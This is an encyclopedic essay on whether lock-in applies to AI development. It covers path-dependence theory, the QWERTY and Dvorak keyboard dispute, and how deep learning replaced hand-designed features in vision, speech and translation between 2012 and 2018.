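# Rapid turnover and lock-in in AI development

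## What lock-in means and how it arises

Lock-in is a state in which an established choice persists because leaving it takes a lot of money or effort, even if a better one exists. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why railway gauges and typewriter keyboards, for example, had survived. People have since used it in arguments about artificial intelligence, where developers are making choices that later systems may inherit. Yet AI also changes unusually fast. Leading methods have been replaced within a few years, and leading products within months.

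Some people fear that early choices in AI will become too difficult to correct. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects decisions about architectures, datasets and training to leave lasting "foundational imprints" on the behaviour of successor systems. Others answer that nothing in AI has lasted long enough to become entrenched. They can cite *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them.

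The product here is a model, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which compute the output through very long chains of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that the network learns during training, which adjusts them over many examples. The architecture is the arrangement of the computations. A provider is a company that runs models and sells access to them.

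### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. For example, more than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. In *Path dependence*, the economic historian Puffert traces that width to George Stephenson, an English engineer who knew it from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when he built modern railways. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but Stephenson's is still in use, including on lines where trains run at 300 kilometres an hour.

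The gauge shows path dependence and lock-in together, but either can occur without the other. The order in which companies release their products may decide who leads a market this year, but if customers can leave freely next year, that is path dependence without lock-in. A technology may also win on its merits, however events unfold, and still be very hard to replace once conditions change. So showing that today's AI methods won because they were the best available would not rule out lock-in.

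Some writers define lock-in differently. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves the term for cases where a past choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable, not just costly. Writers on the long-term future often use it more broadly. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) endorses a definition under which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about its eventual form falls sharply. A government that could change course at any time but never will counts as locked in under that definition. Turnover among AI products is most relevant to the economists' sense, because customers who switch products provide some evidence of how costly switching is.

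### When lock-in is a mistake

History can shape an outcome without anyone having made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that they thought their colleagues were conflating.

First-degree path dependence is harmless. A child parts his hair on the left one morning for no particular reason and goes on doing so for life, and nothing is lost by it. In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that when it mattered. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with the two videocassette formats of the 1970s, VHS and Beta: suppose that buyers settled on VHS, and that Beta later proved the better format in ways that no one at the time could foresee. Third-degree path dependence adds that the error was avoidable. Suppose instead that most buyers already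 preferred Beta, that each was unaware of the others' preference, and that a slim early lead for VHS snowballed. A feasible arrangement would have brought everyone to the better outcome, and people failed to make it. (Liebowitz and Margolis believe neither story. On their account VHS won because its bigger cassette held a whole film.)

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and the test for it is demanding because it includes the cost of arranging a switch. If moving every user to Beta would cost more than the users would gain, staying with VHS is efficient, even if users are unhappy with it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that anyone had found a real case of the third degree, and they dispute even the best-known candidate, the QWERTY keyboard.

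Defenders of path dependence mostly reply that this is the wrong test. Puffert points out that the cases they care about typically involve poor foresight, so no remedy was available. He also credits Paul David, the economist who made the QWERTY case famous, with the idea that lock-in can be interesting because it happens too early, before anyone knows what the different paths are worth.

Much of the worry about AI is a second-degree claim: people fear that developers are settling on a design whose dangers will show only later. Those dangers would still matter even if the market had worked efficiently given what people knew. Some of the worry may also be about third-degree cases. Liebowitz and Margolis list the usual explanations for these, including that some of the people affected cannot coordinate and others are not yet born. A company choosing an AI system weighs its own costs and has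 little reason to weigh a risk that falls on strangers. If somebody could foresee that risk and a feasible alternative existed, the failure would be of the third degree.

### The sources of lock-in

Technologies often improve because people use them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the petrol car as an example of this learning by use. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were briefly better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and production runs widened petrol's small lead until steam could not catch up. Arthur thought, with some caution about the engineering claims, that steam might have been the better technology if it had been developed as much. In general, a method that thousands of engineers have refined will usually beat one that a handful have tried, so its win is weak evidence that it would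 be better after equal effort.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Railways benefited from sharing a gauge with their neighbours because trains could pass between lines without unloading, so new lines nearly always copied the gauge they would connect to, even where their engineers wanted another. So far, network effects look like a weak source of lock-in in AI. Narayanan and Kapur note in *Up the Stack* that OpenAI's attempt at an app store for customised chatbots failed and that the market for add-ons to Anthropic's Claude is too thin to lock anyone in. A provider could create a stronger effect by training on its customers' data, building a better model and so attracting more customers, but businesses have been reluctant to hand over the data.

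Switching costs are what a user must spend or give up to move from one product to another, such as the cost of retraining staff, converting files, or rewriting software. Unlike network effects, they can bind a customer even if nobody else uses the product. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs give a seller power over its existing buyers, while network effects give it power over other buyers as well. Firms that expect to gain such power compete for it in advance with introductory offers. Low prices for access to AI models today are therefore poor evidence that lock-in is absent. They could result from fierce competition, or from providers subsidizing customers they expect to keep.

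Complementary investments are the things people build or learn to go with a technology. On the railways, none of the equipment that the early nineteenth-century lines built for Stephenson's gauge is still in service, but the gauge itself is still in use. Rails and wheels wear out at different times, and whoever replaces one must match the other. Every part of a system can be replaced while the way the parts fit together stays the same, so rapid turnover of components does not by itself show that the system is free of lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a similar process in AI. Graphics processors, the chips that made large neural networks practicable, favoured a path on which better hardware, bigger models and more software reinforced one another, and the same is now true of development tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills.

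The last source of lock-in is shared expectations. People adopting a standard care how many others will adopt it later, so expecting a standard to win can help it win. Arthur remarks that such expectations can be self-fulfilling even when they have little basis. Students and research funders also bet on which technology will win. According to *Expert Assessment*, a dominant type of AI system shapes industry standards, teaching and research priorities, which then help produce the next generation of people who know how to build it. Expectations can also work against an incumbent, because few people will invest much in building around a product that everybody thinks will be obsolete in a year.

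### Arthur's model

Arthur's model of competing technologies, published in its best-known form in 1989, shows how feedback of this kind can turn accidents into a lasting outcome. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must immediately pick A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person's total payoff is an intrinsic payoff, which reflects how well the technology suits that person, plus a bonus of r for every earlier adopter of the same technology.

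In the version that Puffert reproduces, people value their favourite at 10 and the rival at 8, and r is 0.1. Someone who prefers A therefore compares

- A: 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A)
- B: 8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B)

For a person who prefers A, B starts 2 points behind. Each adopter adds 0.1 points, so B closes the gap when it has 20 more adopters than A. If its lead grows any larger, even that person will choose B. In the same way, people who prefer B will choose A once A leads by more than 20.

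While neither technology leads by more than 20, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. Once either technology leads by more than 20, both kinds of people choose it, each choice widens the gap, and nothing inside the model can close it again. This is the case, for instance, when A has 80 adoptions and B has fewer than 60. Arthur showed that with an unlimited supply of adopters, one technology becomes locked in this way with probability one. Each is equally likely to win, and an observer who knew everyone's tastes and every payoff, but not the order of arrival, could only guess which would. A small subsidy to the loser afterwards would achieve nothing. If r were zero, the accidents of arrival order would average out and each technology would end with about half the market.

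The value of r also affects how quickly a market locks in. In a coin-toss process, the average wait before hitting a barrier grows with the square of the distance to it. When r is 0.1, the lead must reach 21, which takes about 440 adoptions on average. When r is 0.01, the lead must reach 201, which takes about 40,000. Feedback one-tenth as strong therefore keeps the market open about 90 times as long, and a new technology may well arrive in the meantime.

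Neither outcome is worse overall in this first version, but Arthur used a variant to show that a market can also settle on the worse technology. In the variant, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. B would be the better choice beyond 30 adopters, but the first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis object that an owner of B who understood its prospects could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money from later ones. This is a fair objection where the owner has rich backers, as several AI providers do. It applies less to a technique that anyone can copy from a published paper, since whoever covered its early losses would have trouble collecting the later gains.

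Suppose now that one technology has won and has 100 users when a newcomer appears with none. A person who values the incumbent itself at 10 would get 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 by joining it. To attract that person, the newcomer must be worth more than 20 to them on its own, twice the value of the incumbent itself. If r is 0.01, the newcomer only has to be worth more than 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 11. The installed base (the existing users, with the equipment, skills and software they have built around the technology) matters as much as r does. If the incumbent has 1,000 users, the newcomer must again be worth more than 20, even with r at 0.01.

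Rapid turnover can therefore have two causes. r may be small, so that a slightly better product is enough to win people over, or r may be substantial, but newcomers have been so much better that people switched anyway. The two cases look the same as long as improvements keep coming. If progress slowed, turnover would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

Arthur's model fits AI badly in two respects. First, its adopters choose once and keep the design as it was when they bought it, whereas a company that rents access to an AI model can choose again next month, and the provider may have upgraded the model in the meantime. Second, returns in Arthur's model depend only on the number of adopters, so quality does not improve with time. AI methods improve through research and cheaper computation whether or not a particular product is gaining users, which gives latecomers an advantage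 that Arthur's newcomer lacks. Both differences are reasons to doubt lock-in. But a newcomer who wants the incumbent's existing users must beat the incumbent's payoff plus those users' switching costs, which Arthur's model did not need to include because its adopters never switch.

Arthur thought that the most common real case of lock-in matched none of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and by the time conditions change, users and surrounding machinery have adapted to it. This kind of lock-in can begin with a good decision and doesn't require an accident. His example was FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s.

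### Supplier, model, method and approach

"Lock-in in AI" might refer to four things. Customers might be unable to leave a supplier, such as OpenAI or Google. They might be reluctant to give up a particular model. Developers might be stuck with a method of building or training models. The chief example is the transformer, an architecture from 2017 in which each position in a text can use information directly from the others. Or the whole field might be committed to an approach, such as using specialised chips to train very large neural networks on vast amounts of data.

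Lock-in to a model, a supplier, a method and an approach can vary independently. Narayanan and Kapur regard the leading models as close to interchangeable but still expect lock-in to suppliers, because a customer's stored documents, accumulated memory, workflows and multi-year contracts are tied to the products built around the model. A provider could replace its model every few months and never lose a client. Users can also become attached to a model without being locked in to its maker. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who liked its manner protested until the company brought it back. A business that moves its work from OpenAI to Anthropic has shown that it can leave a supplier, but its move is no evidence about lock-in to the method or the approach, because both companies' models are large neural networks. A change of method doesn't show that the approach can change either, since the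 transformer and the recurrent networks it displaced, which read a text one step at a time, are both neural networks that learn from data.

The two sides of the dispute often have different items on this list in mind. Demirer and colleagues measured turnover among models and suppliers. Jedlička worries about choices of architecture, data and training, which are mostly matters of method and approach.

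## What the QWERTY case shows and what it requires

The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from the 1870s, and most people who type in English still use it, although keyboards no longer have the moving parts that shaped it. It became the standard example of lock-in, in which an early choice outlasts better ones, after *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that the typewriter industry had settled on the wrong layout and stayed with it. Other economists think the layout was never wrong. Their dispute shows what anyone making the same argument about AI would have to establish.

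### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal typebar against the paper from below, and the typebars tended to clash when a typist struck two keys in quick succession. The typist could not see the print, so a stuck bar might keep stamping the same letter until somebody lifted the carriage to look. Sholes started from alphabetical order and spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, sold the manufacturing rights to the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics finished the layout.

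QWERTY's success did not look likely at first. The machine cost $125 and sold badly in the depression of the 1870s. According to David, there were not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors avoided typebar clashes by building machines without typebars, which let them arrange the keys as they liked. The Hammond and Blickensderfer machines came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. The industry converged on QWERTY in the mid-1890s, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

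David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which he says typists learned on Remington's keyboard from the start. Each sale of a QWERTY machine gave typists slightly more reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices slightly more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Arthur's model has the same kind of feedback. It was much easier to change the machines than to retrain the typists, because a rival manufacturer could fit QWERTY keys cheaply, while a trained typist had to unlearn a habit. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option. Employers could have paid for retraining, but David thinks they had little reason to invest in a skill that typists could take to another employer.

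### The trials of Dvorak's keyboard

The industry chose wrongly only if a better layout existed. David's candidate was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. It puts the most common letters on the home row and shares the work more evenly between the hands. David relied on wartime experiments by the US Navy, which had reportedly shown that typists' extra speed would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

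*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), by Liebowitz and Margolis, describes a 1944 Navy report comparing training on Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards. They had trouble finding the report and eventually got a copy from a group called Dvorak International. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak for two hours a day, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen by 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent.

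The comparison has serious faults. The report does not explain how the Navy picked either group. The Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity but began far below the Navy's standard, so almost any training might have helped them. The Navy measured their gain from their first and last tests, but it measured the QWERTY typists' gain from the averages of their first four and last four tests. Averaging the first four counts some of the early learning as part of the starting speed, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and a later researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment.

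Sceptics prefer the trial run by Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, and published as the General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956). Ten government typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten typists of similar skill who received the same instruction on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

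Strong may not have been neutral either. *Dvorak keyboard*, a post on an internet message board, quotes a 1949 letter in which he opposed buying Dvorak keyboards because he had developed his own material for raising output on the standard one. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show that he rigged anything. A bigger limitation is that his trial tested whether people who already typed on QWERTY should change. Retraining them took more than 100 hours, which is the kind of switching cost David's argument requires. The trial counts against Dvorak's layout only because the retrained typists improved more slowly than the QWERTY group after catching up, and ten typists in each group is a small sample for judging that.

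Later trials found small differences. Six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had recovered up to 97.6 per cent of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours of training on Dvorak. Neither trial gave a comparison group the same extra hours on QWERTY.

A simulation avoids the problem of retraining. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, ran a computer model of a skilled typist's hands on several layouts and got 56 words a minute on QWERTY and 58 on Dvorak, an advantage of about 5 per cent. Two other calculations they cite gave 2.6 per cent and, at most, 11 per cent. They note that QWERTY overworks the left hand and the top row, but they explain the small gap by Sholes's efforts to separate letters that often occur together.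 As a side effect, typists often use different hands for successive letters, which is fast.

About 5 per cent seems a reasonable guess for Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY in ordinary typing, though it could be well off. Some estimates are much higher. *Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards* gives 15 to 20 per cent for short copying tests and 25 to 50 per cent for routine office typing. In 2017 Anson, Simpson and colleagues controlled for people's earlier practice on QWERTY and found that Dvorak typists were faster and that their lead grew with practice, but they tested only one-handed layouts. A better trial would teach each layout from scratch to large, comparable groups of beginners. Dvorak's own studies compared pupils of different ages in different schools, who took different tests.

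A gap of that size could keep typists stuck with QWERTY. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours. Typing 5 per cent faster saves a little under 5 per cent of typing time, so a typist would need about 2,100 hours of typing to recover those 100 hours, or about two working years at four hours a day. If Dvorak were 40 per cent faster, the top of the range in an Apple advertisement that David quotes, the typist would recover them after 350 hours, or about four months.

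### The attack on the story and the replies

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They disputed the popular history as well as the weak trials. Popular accounts trace QWERTY's victory to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist, beat a man who hunted for each key on a rival machine, the Caligraph. But there were many such contests. Within weeks McGurrin won another in New York at 95.8 words a minute, just ahead of May Orr at 95.2. In 1889 George McBride typed 129 words a minute blindfolded on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard. McBride's result is also a problem for David's account, since it shows that people could touch-type on other keyboards before the market had settled on one.

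The Reason article points out that a better keyboard also had ways into the market. In the 1880s and 1890s, most offices buying a typewriter had no typists yet, and most future typists had no layout to unlearn. Manufacturers ran placement services that could have supplied people trained on their own layouts. Even in the 1930s, converting a machine cost only $5. And if retraining paid for itself in ten days, the savings would have repaid its cost at least 23 times over in a year, and surely some large employer would have noticed. This is a good argument against the Navy's ten-day figure, but a much weaker one against a 5 per cent gap between the keyboards, because the employer then waits two years to recover the cost of retraining and may lose the typist in the meantime.

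Liebowitz and Margolis cite three ergonomic studies that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, and they interpret these results as showing no clear advantage. Kay (2011) replies in *Separating Myth from Probability* that firms normally compete over margins of that size, so a product with such a lead ought to win unless something is blocking it.

David answered the critics in general terms in David (1999), *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, and again a year later. He objected that path dependence does not require a bad outcome and that QWERTY was only ever a minor illustration. He also thought the critics had misplaced the burden of proof. Where each user's choice affects the others, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picks the best option, so those who believe it did should show it. It is circular to reply that firms would have switched if switching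 were worthwhile, because what is profitable for one firm, given what everyone else uses, may differ from what would have been best for all of them. He also argued that comparing keyboards today leaves out the losses people bore on older machines and whatever they spent on making the best of a poor standard.

These are fair points about the theory, but they don't supply the missing evidence. QWERTY can prove that markets keep inferior standards only if it is significantly inferior itself. The criticism is much weaker when QWERTY is used just to illustrate how people might get stuck.

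*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) describes lock-in as a region that a system cannot leave without a shock from outside. One such shock came in the 1950s, when microwave transmission began to undermine the regulations that governed American telephone companies. This bears directly on turnover, because David argues that pointing to change disproves lock-in only if the forces of change act at full strength in every part of the economy all the time.

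### Accident or design

David's story also has an element of chance, which Kay's work has weakened. The typebars in Sholes's machine hung in a circle, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a test that used Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. Typing it on the QWERTY machine would bring neighbouring typebars together only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times, about 16 times as many, with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. Sholes had found a very good solution to the jamming problem. Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was a clever design, not an accident of history, and they want economists to stop using it as their model of an inferior standard.

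But Dvorak was designing for later machines, on which jamming mattered less. In 2011, Kay himself described QWERTY as a near-optimal solution to a temporary problem and took this as support for David. QWERTY fits the pattern that Arthur thought most common, in which a sensible choice outlives the conditions that made it sensible. David's use of "accident" can also include deliberate choices, as long as the people making them gave little weight to the consequences that interest us now. Sholes and Densmore were trying to sell a working machine and had no reason to think about people typing on computers.

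Business strategy may also have played a part. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Keyboards Have the QWERTY Layout* attributes much of QWERTY's success to an 1893 merger, in which Remington and several other large manufacturers formed the Union Typewriter Company and adopted the layout. If so, the standard owed less to thousands of separate choices by typists and offices than David supposed, though it could still have been hard to abandon afterwards.

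### Excess inertia and excess momentum

In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained why people might not switch to a better standard even if they would all gain by switching together. In a simple example of their reasoning, two offices need to use the same standard. Each gets 10 if both keep the old one and 12 if both adopt a new one. An office that switches alone gets 6, and one left behind gets 5.

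When each office knows the other's payoffs, the better standard wins, because whichever office moves first can count on the other to follow and get 12 rather than 5. Suppose instead that each is unsure whether the other likes the new standard and puts the chance that it would follow at one half. Moving first is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, which is less than the 10 from staying put. Both offices wait, and the new standard fails even though both would prefer it. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking helps if both offices want to move, since each only needs to believe that the chance of the other following is above two-thirds. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make the inertia worse when the offices' interests differ.

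Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper showed that a market can also switch to a new technology too readily, which they called excess momentum. Suppose that 100 people use an old technology and cannot leave it, while 50 newcomers are about to choose. The old technology is worth 10 points in itself and a new one is worth 21, and everyone gains 0.1 points for each person on the same technology. If the newcomers all join the old one, they get 10 + 0.1 × 150 = 25 points each. If they all choose the new one, they get 21 + 0.1 × 50 = 26. They therefore choose the new one and gain 50 points in total, but each existing user misses out on the 5 points that the newcomers would have brought, a total loss of 500. An early product announcement alone can cause this by persuading people to wait. Rapid turnover is therefore not always a sign that a market is working well.

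### Converters

A converter is a device or program that lets users of one standard work with another. It weakens lock-in mainly by letting people move one at a time. If a converter raised the payoff of the office that moves alone from 6 to 9, moving first would be worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 9 = 10.5, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. In 1988, Paul David and Julie Bunn studied a historical example, the rotary converter. From the 1890s it let electricity companies supply their old direct-current networks from new alternating-current stations, so they did not have to replace everything at once.

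Converters can also make it easier to stay with an older standard. In later work, Farrell and Saloner found that an imperfect converter may leave people divided between two standards when they would otherwise have settled on one.

In the 1980s, the Apple IIc computer gave typists a partial converter, a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. David doubted that many people would use it. Software can now do the same on almost any computer, yet few people have changed to Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis count this against the claim that Dvorak is better. But the switch converts only the machine, and an experienced typist may reasonably decline to spend 100 hours relearning for a 5 per cent gain. Beginners' choice of QWERTY is harder to explain, because they have no old habit to lose. Either the gain is too small for anyone to bother about, or schools and shared computers still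 make QWERTY the safe layout to learn.

### Five conditions for a QWERTY-style argument

The keyboard argument works only if five conditions all hold, but some other kinds of lock-in need fewer. Railways, for example, have durable track instead of durable skill, and Puffert notes that they face the cost of coordinating with neighbouring lines as well as the cost of moving the rails. In AI, the conditions that hold may also differ between suppliers, models, methods and the approach as a whole.

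1. The quality gap is modest. A very large gap pays for the switch, as the typist who breaks even after four months shows, and without any gap there is nothing to regret. In AI this condition would be present if challengers were typically a few per cent better than what they hoped to replace, and absent if they did the same work at a fraction of the cost.

2. Rivals improve slowly. Dvorak's layout has barely changed since he patented it, so someone who had good reason to refuse it in 1936 has much the same reason now, whereas a lead that grew every year would eventually exceed any fixed cost of leaving. The sign of this in AI would be alternatives that stay about the same distance from the established method year after year, and the sign of its absence would be an alternative whose lead keeps growing.

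3. Users have a lasting skill that works only with the old standard. If people could learn a new keyboard in an afternoon, a whole office could change on a Monday. AI would meet this condition if know-how built up on one model or method lost most of its value on another and took months to rebuild, and would fail it if people adjusted within days.

4. Users need to match one another. Otherwise each new typist could simply learn the better layout, and QWERTY would have retired along with the last people trained on it. This would hold in AI if a developer who chose differently lost the use of software, chips or trained staff that exist because of everyone else's choices, and it would not hold if the developer could change alone without losing any of these.

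5. There is no cheap converter. With one, people can move separately and keep most of what they have built. In AI the condition would be present if moving meant rewriting software and rebuilding data by hand, and absent if a compatibility program or automatic translation did the job for a small part of that cost.

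## How deep learning displaced hand-designed features, 2012 to 2018

Around 2010, most programs that recognised images, transcribed speech or translated text relied on methods that specialists had spent years refining. By the end of 2018, neural networks had largely replaced those methods in all three fields. This turnover is a useful test of the QWERTY argument because the specialists gave up the old methods despite the skill they had built up in using them.

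A feature is a quantity that a program calculates from raw data and uses to make a decision. A spam filter, for example, might count the capital letters in each email. In older methods, people chose most features by hand, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. Deep learning instead trains a neural network with many successive stages of computation. Training adjusts the early stages until they calculate useful features, so nobody has to design them.

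### Vision

Around 2010, a typical program for naming the main object in a photograph worked in three steps. First, it used a hand-designed formula called SIFT to describe many small patches of the photograph by the direction and strength of their edges. It then combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers, often by a method called the Fisher vector. Finally, a linear classifier scored each possible label by multiplying every number in the list by a weight and adding the results. Only the classifier learned from the labels on the training photographs.

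*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives much of the credit for the field's later progress to the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010. Every team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same test photographs. A program could suggest five labels for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the percentage of photographs for which all five were wrong.

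Entries using hand-designed features won the ImageNet competition in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2 per cent and in 2011 with 25.8 per cent. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won with a neural network, now called AlexNet, that got 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training data. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used Fisher vectors, got 26.2 per cent. This was almost ten points behind AlexNet without the extra data and slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the hand-designed approach had stopped improving.

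*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, trained on graphics chips. Its input was the raw colour values of the photograph. Its first five stages were convolutional, meaning each slid small learned patterns across the image and recorded where they matched. The learned stages replaced both SIFT and the Fisher vector. The last stage still scored each label with a weighted sum, much as the old classifier had, but the features in that sum were now learned.

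Other teams switched to deep convolutional networks within a year. According to the organisers' review, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of entries used them in 2013, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. Nine of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification contest had a lower error than AlexNet, including some that had lost to it with hand-designed features. Oxford's error fell from 27.0 per cent in 2012 to 15.2 per cent in 2013, and Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3 per cent. The winning error fell to 3.57 per cent in 2015, below the error of about 5 per cent for a trained person on the same task, and to 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

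### Speech

A speech recogniser of the same period first cut the recording into very short frames and reduced each frame to a few numbers. Engineers had designed these numbers to keep what distinguishes one speech sound from another and discard the rest. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the typical numbers for each sound as a combination of bell curves, then scored how well the frame fitted each of thousands of possible fragments of speech. A hidden Markov model joined the fragments into a sequence, allowing for differences in speaking speed. A separate language model favoured likely sequences of words.

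At first, neural networks took over only the scoring. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), research groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly compared networks with highly tuned Gaussian mixtures on five large tasks. The errors in the table are percentages of words, except for Bing, where they are percentages of whole sentences.

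| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0 (with more training speech) | 12.3 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |

The network made fewer errors on all five tasks, but the size of the advantage varied. On Switchboard it made a third fewer and matched an older system that had trained on more than six times as much speech. On broadcast news it made only 7 per cent fewer.

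Networks of this kind first did well in 2009, on a small set of speech recordings called TIMIT. Within three years they were beating the best systems at some of the largest companies in the field. The method researchers developed for Bing voice search also worked on Switchboard without changes, so groups trying it did not have to start again for each task.

Replacing the Gaussian mixtures also removed the reason for some of the hand-designed measurements. Gaussian mixtures work best when the numbers describing a frame are roughly independent, and engineers had processed the sound to make them so. Neural networks did not need this, and on TIMIT they did better with simpler measurements of the energy at different frequencies, which cut the error by 1.7 percentage points. Engineers had kept the more elaborate measurements partly because they suited the next step in the pipeline, just as QWERTY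 had suited a machine whose typebars jammed.

### Translation and other language tasks

In the 2000s and early 2010s, most translation programs were phrase-based. They compared millions of sentences with their human translations and built a table of short phrases, with a probability for each possible translation. To translate a new sentence, the program split it into phrases, looked up their translations, tried them in different orders and chose the version with the best total score, which included a separate score for fluency. Engineers decided which scores to include, and training determined the weight of each.

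Neural translation uses one network that takes in the whole source sentence and produces the translation piece by piece. It needs no phrase table, reordering rules or separate measure of fluency. The early systems were recurrent networks.

The main machine translation competition is WMT, where teams translate the same news articles each year. The textbook page *Neural Network Models* records that the first competitive fully neural system took part in 2015. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that, among teams that used only the official training data, Edinburgh's neural systems came first or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. The next year the figure was 11 out of 12, according to *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017).

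Companies moved just as fast. In *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, Popescu-Belis (2019) dates the switch to neural systems at Google, Bing, DeepL and Systran to around the end of 2016, little more than a year after that first competitive entry. He adds that the field's earlier move from hand-written rules to phrase-based statistics took considerably longer. Systran, which went through both changes, was building rule-based translators in the early 1970s and by 2017 was entering WMT with a purely neural system (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017*).

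Google's switch is the best documented. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that the new system made 60 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based one it was to replace. That figure seems to come from people's ratings of the translations, not a count of mistakes. Raters scored 500 sentences in each of six translation directions on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 per cent of the gap between the old system and human translators. From English to Spanish, it closed 87 per cent.

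The 60 per cent reduction in errors was measured on single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which are easier to translate than long documents. Other measures showed smaller gains. On a public English-to-French test, a single neural model scored 38.95 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one, while the best phrase-based system scored 37.0. In another study that Popescu-Belis summarises, professional translators corrected the output of an earlier neural system. It had made about 20 per cent fewer mistakes than phrase-based systems in the choice and form of words, and up to 50 per cent fewer in word order. The improvement was large, but "60 per cent fewer errors" probably overstates what an ordinary user would have noticed.

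Programs for other language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, had relied on features like each word's part of speech, its grammatical role and whether it appeared on a list of place names. In 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer that first learned to fill in words missing from ordinary text and then needed only brief further training for each task. Popescu-Belis notes that it set new records on 11 language benchmarks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the systems it beat were already neural networks, so its results are weak evidence about how neural networks compare with hand-designed features, but they showed that one pretrained model could replace many networks designed for separate tasks.

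### Why specialists' skill did not protect the old methods

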